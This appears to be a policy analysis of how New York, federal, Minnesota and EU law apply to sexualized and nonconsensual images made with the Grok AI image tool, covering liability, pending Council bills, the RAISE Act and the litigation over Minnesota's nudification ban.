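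The First Amendment offers users in New York little protection for fake sexual images of real children. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers the state upheld the conviction of a man who had put girls' faces on the bodies of naked women. The court reasoned that the girls were real and identifiable, even though the bodies were not theirs.

The main uncertainty is what counts as "sexually explicit conduct", which includes sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. Courts have sometimes found such exhibition in pictures of clothed children, depending on the pose and the focus of the picture, but an ordinary swimsuit picture generally does not qualify. New York's own crimes of promoting and possessing a sexual performance by a child also require sexual conduct, which includes lewd exhibition of the genitals.

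Federal law requires X and SpaceXAI to report apparent abuse material to the national reporting center once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The criminal law applies to companies as well as users, and Section 230 does not protect them from federal prosecution. But a prosecutor would have to show that the company acted knowingly. SpaceXAI knew that Grok sometimes made such pictures, but it would be considerably harder to prove that it knew about a particular one, because Grok generates them automatically in a few seconds.

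### Who is liable in three typical cases

The table applies these laws to three kinds of picture, assuming that the person shown is real and did not consent.

| Picture | User | X, as the network | SpaceXAI, as the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official edited into a bikini | No intimate-image law applies | No duty to remove it | No duty to prevent it |
| An adult shown nude | A state crime if he shares it to cause harm, and a federal one if sharing it causes harm; neither if he keeps it | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Possibly liable if @Grok publishes it, but not for making it |
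| A minor sexualized | A crime to possess or share if explicit; an ordinary swimsuit picture usually isn't | Must report explicit material it knows about | The same crimes apply, if a prosecutor can prove knowledge |

The largest gap, shown in the right-hand column, is that no New York or federal intimate-image law requires a company to build a generator that blocks requests to undress adults. Adult victims have to rely on claims under general law, including the product-design claims now before the courts.

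Consumer law may offer the state another route. Since February 2026, the FAIR Business Practices Act has let New York's attorney general sue over unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A woman cannot reasonably prevent strangers from editing her photograph, and the harm does not depend on full nudity, so this test could cover even the bikini case. The new power took effect after the surge of December and January, so it could apply only to later pictures.

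### The Council's bills

Of the Council's AI bills reported at the October hearings, only Intro 504 deals directly with what a generator may depict. According to *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, the bill would let elected officials and candidates notify the owner of an AI system in writing that they do not authorize pictures, audio or video using their likeness. The owner would then have to block such content. A violation would be a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction, and the official could ask a court for an order against further use. The Committee of the Whole has laid the bill over, putting off a vote.

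Nantasha Williams, the Council's deputy speaker, introduced Intro 504 on January 29, 2026, at the height of the outcry over Grok, but the proposal is older than the outcry. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1196* (2025) shows nearly the same bill in February 2025, a month before Grok could edit uploaded photographs. The bill is about AI depictions of officials doing things they never did. In explaining it, Williams told BKReader that AI "poses a serious threat to public trust".

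The bill would cover an image of an official in a bikini, which no intimate-image law does. If Council Speaker Julie Menin had sent SpaceXAI a notice under it before her October demonstration, Grok would have had to refuse her request. But the bill would not have protected Ashley St. Clair, the Tennessee teenagers or most of the other people in Grok's pictures, because they neither hold office nor are running for it.

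An editing request doesn't have to name anyone, so SpaceXAI would have to compare uploaded faces with those of every official who had opted out. That is technically possible for a few hundred people. The bill also exempts media processed by a third party that the owner does not control, which could cover some pictures made through Grok's developer interface.

A similar bill in Albany, also on LegiPlex, might not cover Grok because it would apply only to systems "whose primary function is to generate visual or auditory media". SpaceXAI moved image creation into the main Grok assistant in November and could now argue that the system's primary function is answering questions.

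Menin's whistleblower bill would work indirectly, by giving whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law, according to BKReader. BKReader lists it as Introduction 2605, which may be a temporary file number, since the session had reached only 919 in late May. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the plan as a pilot program and the first of its kind in the country.

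A reward might have encouraged an employee to report weak image filters in the summer of 2025, before the surge. Devin Kim, the engineer who testified about the company's small safety staff, worked there at the time. But a reward paid out of fines is available only if the company is fined for breaking a law, so an insider who reported bikini edits would receive nothing if no law requires a generator to refuse them.

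In November 2025 the New York City Council passed a package called the GUARD Act, which it said would set "enforceable standards" and create a new office to oversee them (New York City Council, 2025). The package covers the city's own use of AI, so it would not apply to a private individual's use of Grok.

The second body is still only a proposal. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes an office of AI oversight within the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Council Member Julie Won introduced the bill in May, and it is in committee. The office would take complaints that someone had used AI in violation of consumer laws the department already enforces, and would recommend action. It could not create a new ban on undressing people in images, but it could examine whether SpaceXAI misleads New Yorkers when it advertises protections that do not work. Had the office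 existed in January, complaints in the first days of the month would have given the city an early warning.

The September bill that would let New Yorkers sue over inadequate safeguards is probably the Council's most direct response to weak image filters. Its effect on Grok would depend on how it defines a safeguard and an injury, and on whether it covers humiliating pictures without nudity.

### The RAISE Act

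New York State's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027 to large developers of frontier models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act very probably covers SpaceXAI, given the company's size and the computing power it uses to train Grok.

Under an amendment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, according to PolicyRisk. It must also pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure. Victims cannot sue under the act, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident or to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for each later one.

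The three million sexualized images that Grok produced in eleven days would almost certainly not have counted as critical safety incidents or required a report under the amended act. The act largely follows California's SB 53, which defines such incidents as stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise such a risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would almost certainly not have required a report either, because it set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

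The act might still have a small effect if SpaceXAI chose to include image safeguards in its published framework, because the attorney general could then try to hold the company to them. But nothing requires the company to include them, and the possibility of a penalty is a reason to leave them out.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota regulates the tool itself. Its law, the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, took effect on August 1, 2026. The owner of a website, app or other service must not let a user "nudify" an image, or do it on the user's behalf, even if nobody shares the result. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person pictured.

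How much Minnesota's law covers depends heavily on its definition of an intimate part. It borrows that definition from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast and does not require them to be naked. An edit that changes a woman's winter coat to a bikini can therefore break the law. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which defends the ban, accepts this reading. It distinguishes a swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a clothed person whom the technology shows in one, and says that the ban covers only the second.

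The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so ordinary photo-editing software remains legal. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the ban as part of a shift from punishing users toward restricting tools, and notes that Texas and California also have laws aimed at operators.

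SpaceXAI sued in the last week of July, under its old name, xAI. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing people from spreading fake nudes, but argues that the ban restricts far more speech than that. By the state's account of the company's filings, its main objections are:

- The ban covers pictures without nudity, and has no exception for political, artistic, scientific or medical ones. One of its examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.
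- It covers adults who want an altered picture of themselves.
- It makes a company liable even if the company prohibits nudification and enforces that rule.
- Existing laws against sharing such images, including the Take It Down Act, restrict less speech.

The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. A law passes this test only if it serves a compelling government interest by the least restrictive effective means.

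Minnesota replies that it is regulating a tool, and that Grok Imagine has no ideas of its own to express. It therefore argues that the court should apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law to burden speech incidentally, but not substantially more than necessary. It says the satirist can still draw the strongman or create his image in Photoshop, and a consenting adult can still take a nude photograph. The state also argues that laws about sharing come too late, because the harm occurs when the tool makes the picture.

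Minnesota's best evidence comes from SpaceXAI's own complaint. According to the brief, the company said there that in 2026 alone it suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. SpaceXAI presumably cited these figures to show that it polices Grok, but Minnesota uses them to show how much illegal material existing laws had failed to prevent.

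The claim that the ban has nothing to do with content is less convincing. Whether an edit is legal depends on which part of the body the picture shows, and a court cannot decide that without looking at the picture. The state probably has a stronger argument that the ban is narrow enough to survive even strict scrutiny, at least for nudes and for sexual pictures of children. The law looks most vulnerable in the Speedo example, because there it extends a rule justified by sexual abuse to pictures that may show no nudity.

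SpaceXAI's complaint about strict liability also has some force. Suppose a good filter misses 1% of prohibited requests and lets 1,600 images through worldwide each day, as in the earlier example based on Grok's January output. If one in a hundred of those came from Minnesota, the company would face a maximum penalty of

16 × $500,000 = $8 million a day

A judge does not have to impose the maximum penalty. But under the law as written, the only difference between a company with a filter that is 99% effective and one with no filter is the number of violations.

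Both sides' arguments could hurt them elsewhere. Minnesota argues that Grok is only a tool because it merely helps users generate their own content. SpaceXAI could quote that line in a Section 230 defense, where it wants the user treated as the creator. If SpaceXAI claimed Grok's pictures as its own protected speech, it would strengthen the damages suits that call the company the author of those pictures.

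### What the courts have decided so far

No court has ruled on whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. US District Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 to block it temporarily. On September 4 he refused to block it for the rest of the lawsuit, mainly because SpaceXAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". MPR News (2026) reported that he also called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

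Frank turned the company down again on September 9, when it asked him to suspend the law during its appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026). The federal appeals court in St. Louis then granted that request on October 2 (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

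The order is a setback for the state, because courts normally consider the challenger's chance of success before they suspend a law, but it is weak evidence of how the case will end. In February, by contrast, the same appeals court left Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes in force during a challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Neither order binds judges in New York.

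*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok changed in Minnesota during the two months the ban applied, before the September ruling. According to the state's brief, SpaceXAI described image editing as a feature it could switch off selectively. A state can therefore change what Grok does for its residents without waiting for a national rule.

### Could New York City pass a similar law?

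The Council can pass laws for the safety and welfare of New Yorkers, but those laws must not conflict with state law or regulate a field the state has reserved for itself. In *People v. Diack* (2015), New York's highest court struck down a Nassau County law on where sex offenders could live because the state's rules were detailed enough to exclude local ones.

State law does not appear to occupy the field of intimate images. The city's and the state's misdemeanors have coexisted since 2019, and neither addresses the maker of an image generator, so a city rule on generators would fill a gap without contradicting state law. The RAISE Act would be a bigger obstacle to city rules on catastrophic risk, which it covers in detail, than to rules on images, which it doesn't cover.

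Federal law is the more serious limit. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state and local laws, so the city could not make X pay for fake nudes that users upload from elsewhere. Whether the city could penalize SpaceXAI for pictures that Grok makes depends on who counts as their creator, which is unsettled. New York's criminal law avoids the question with a clause, quoted in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*, under which the law neither limits nor enlarges Section 230's protection. Minnesota's ban has a similar clause. Such clauses keep a law from contradicting Section 230 on its face but leave open whether a company is liable.

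President Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. An executive order cannot displace state or city law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Intro 504 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a ban on fake nudes. Under the bill, a mayor could send one letter to block both fake nudes and pictures of the mayor in a clown costume. Mocking politicians is at the core of what the First Amendment protects, but the bill's summary mentions no exception for satire and no requirement that a picture be realistic or harmful.

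If the Council passed it, a lawsuit would be likely. X sued Minnesota in 2025 over the state's election deepfake law, citing free speech and Section 230, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). X also sued New York that year over the state's law on reporting hate speech.

A city law would have a better chance of surviving in court if it covered only realistic nude or sexual pictures of identifiable people, made without their consent, and penalized companies for lacking reasonable safeguards rather than for every failure. Such a law would avoid most of SpaceXAI's objections to the Minnesota ban, but it would not cover many of the bikini pictures. The Council could extend it to "nearly nude" images, as Canadian legislators proposed for their criminal law, but that would increase the risk of losing in court.

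Enforcement would be harder for a city than for a state. SpaceXAI can estimate a user's location from an IP address, but a phone in Jersey City may be hard to tell from one in Manhattan. The company could switch off the feature across the region, or argue that the city was in effect regulating its neighbors.

### The European ban

The European Union has gone further than any American government. Its ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement that month, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July.

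Like Minnesota's law, the ban concerns what an AI system can do, not only what users publish. But it applies across 27 countries, so SpaceXAI cannot avoid it by switching off a feature in one small market. The ban is on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike Minnesota's penalty, which can grow with every picture that gets past the safeguards, a fine based on turnover doesn't depend on the number of pictures.

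The European Parliament's negotiating position would have exempted systems with effective safety measures. That approach addresses SpaceXAI's complaint about strict liability, because liability would depend on whether the company built adequate protections, not on whether they ever failed. Regulators would mainly have to judge how well the filters work, and for that they would need the refusal and failure rates that SpaceXAI has not yet disclosed.

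European law also protects free expression, and SpaceXAI could challenge the ban in court. European judges would weigh expression against privacy and human dignity, without the American presumption against rules based on content. For now, users in Paris have a legal protection against Grok's image tools. Users in Minneapolis had that protection for two months, and users in New York have never had it.
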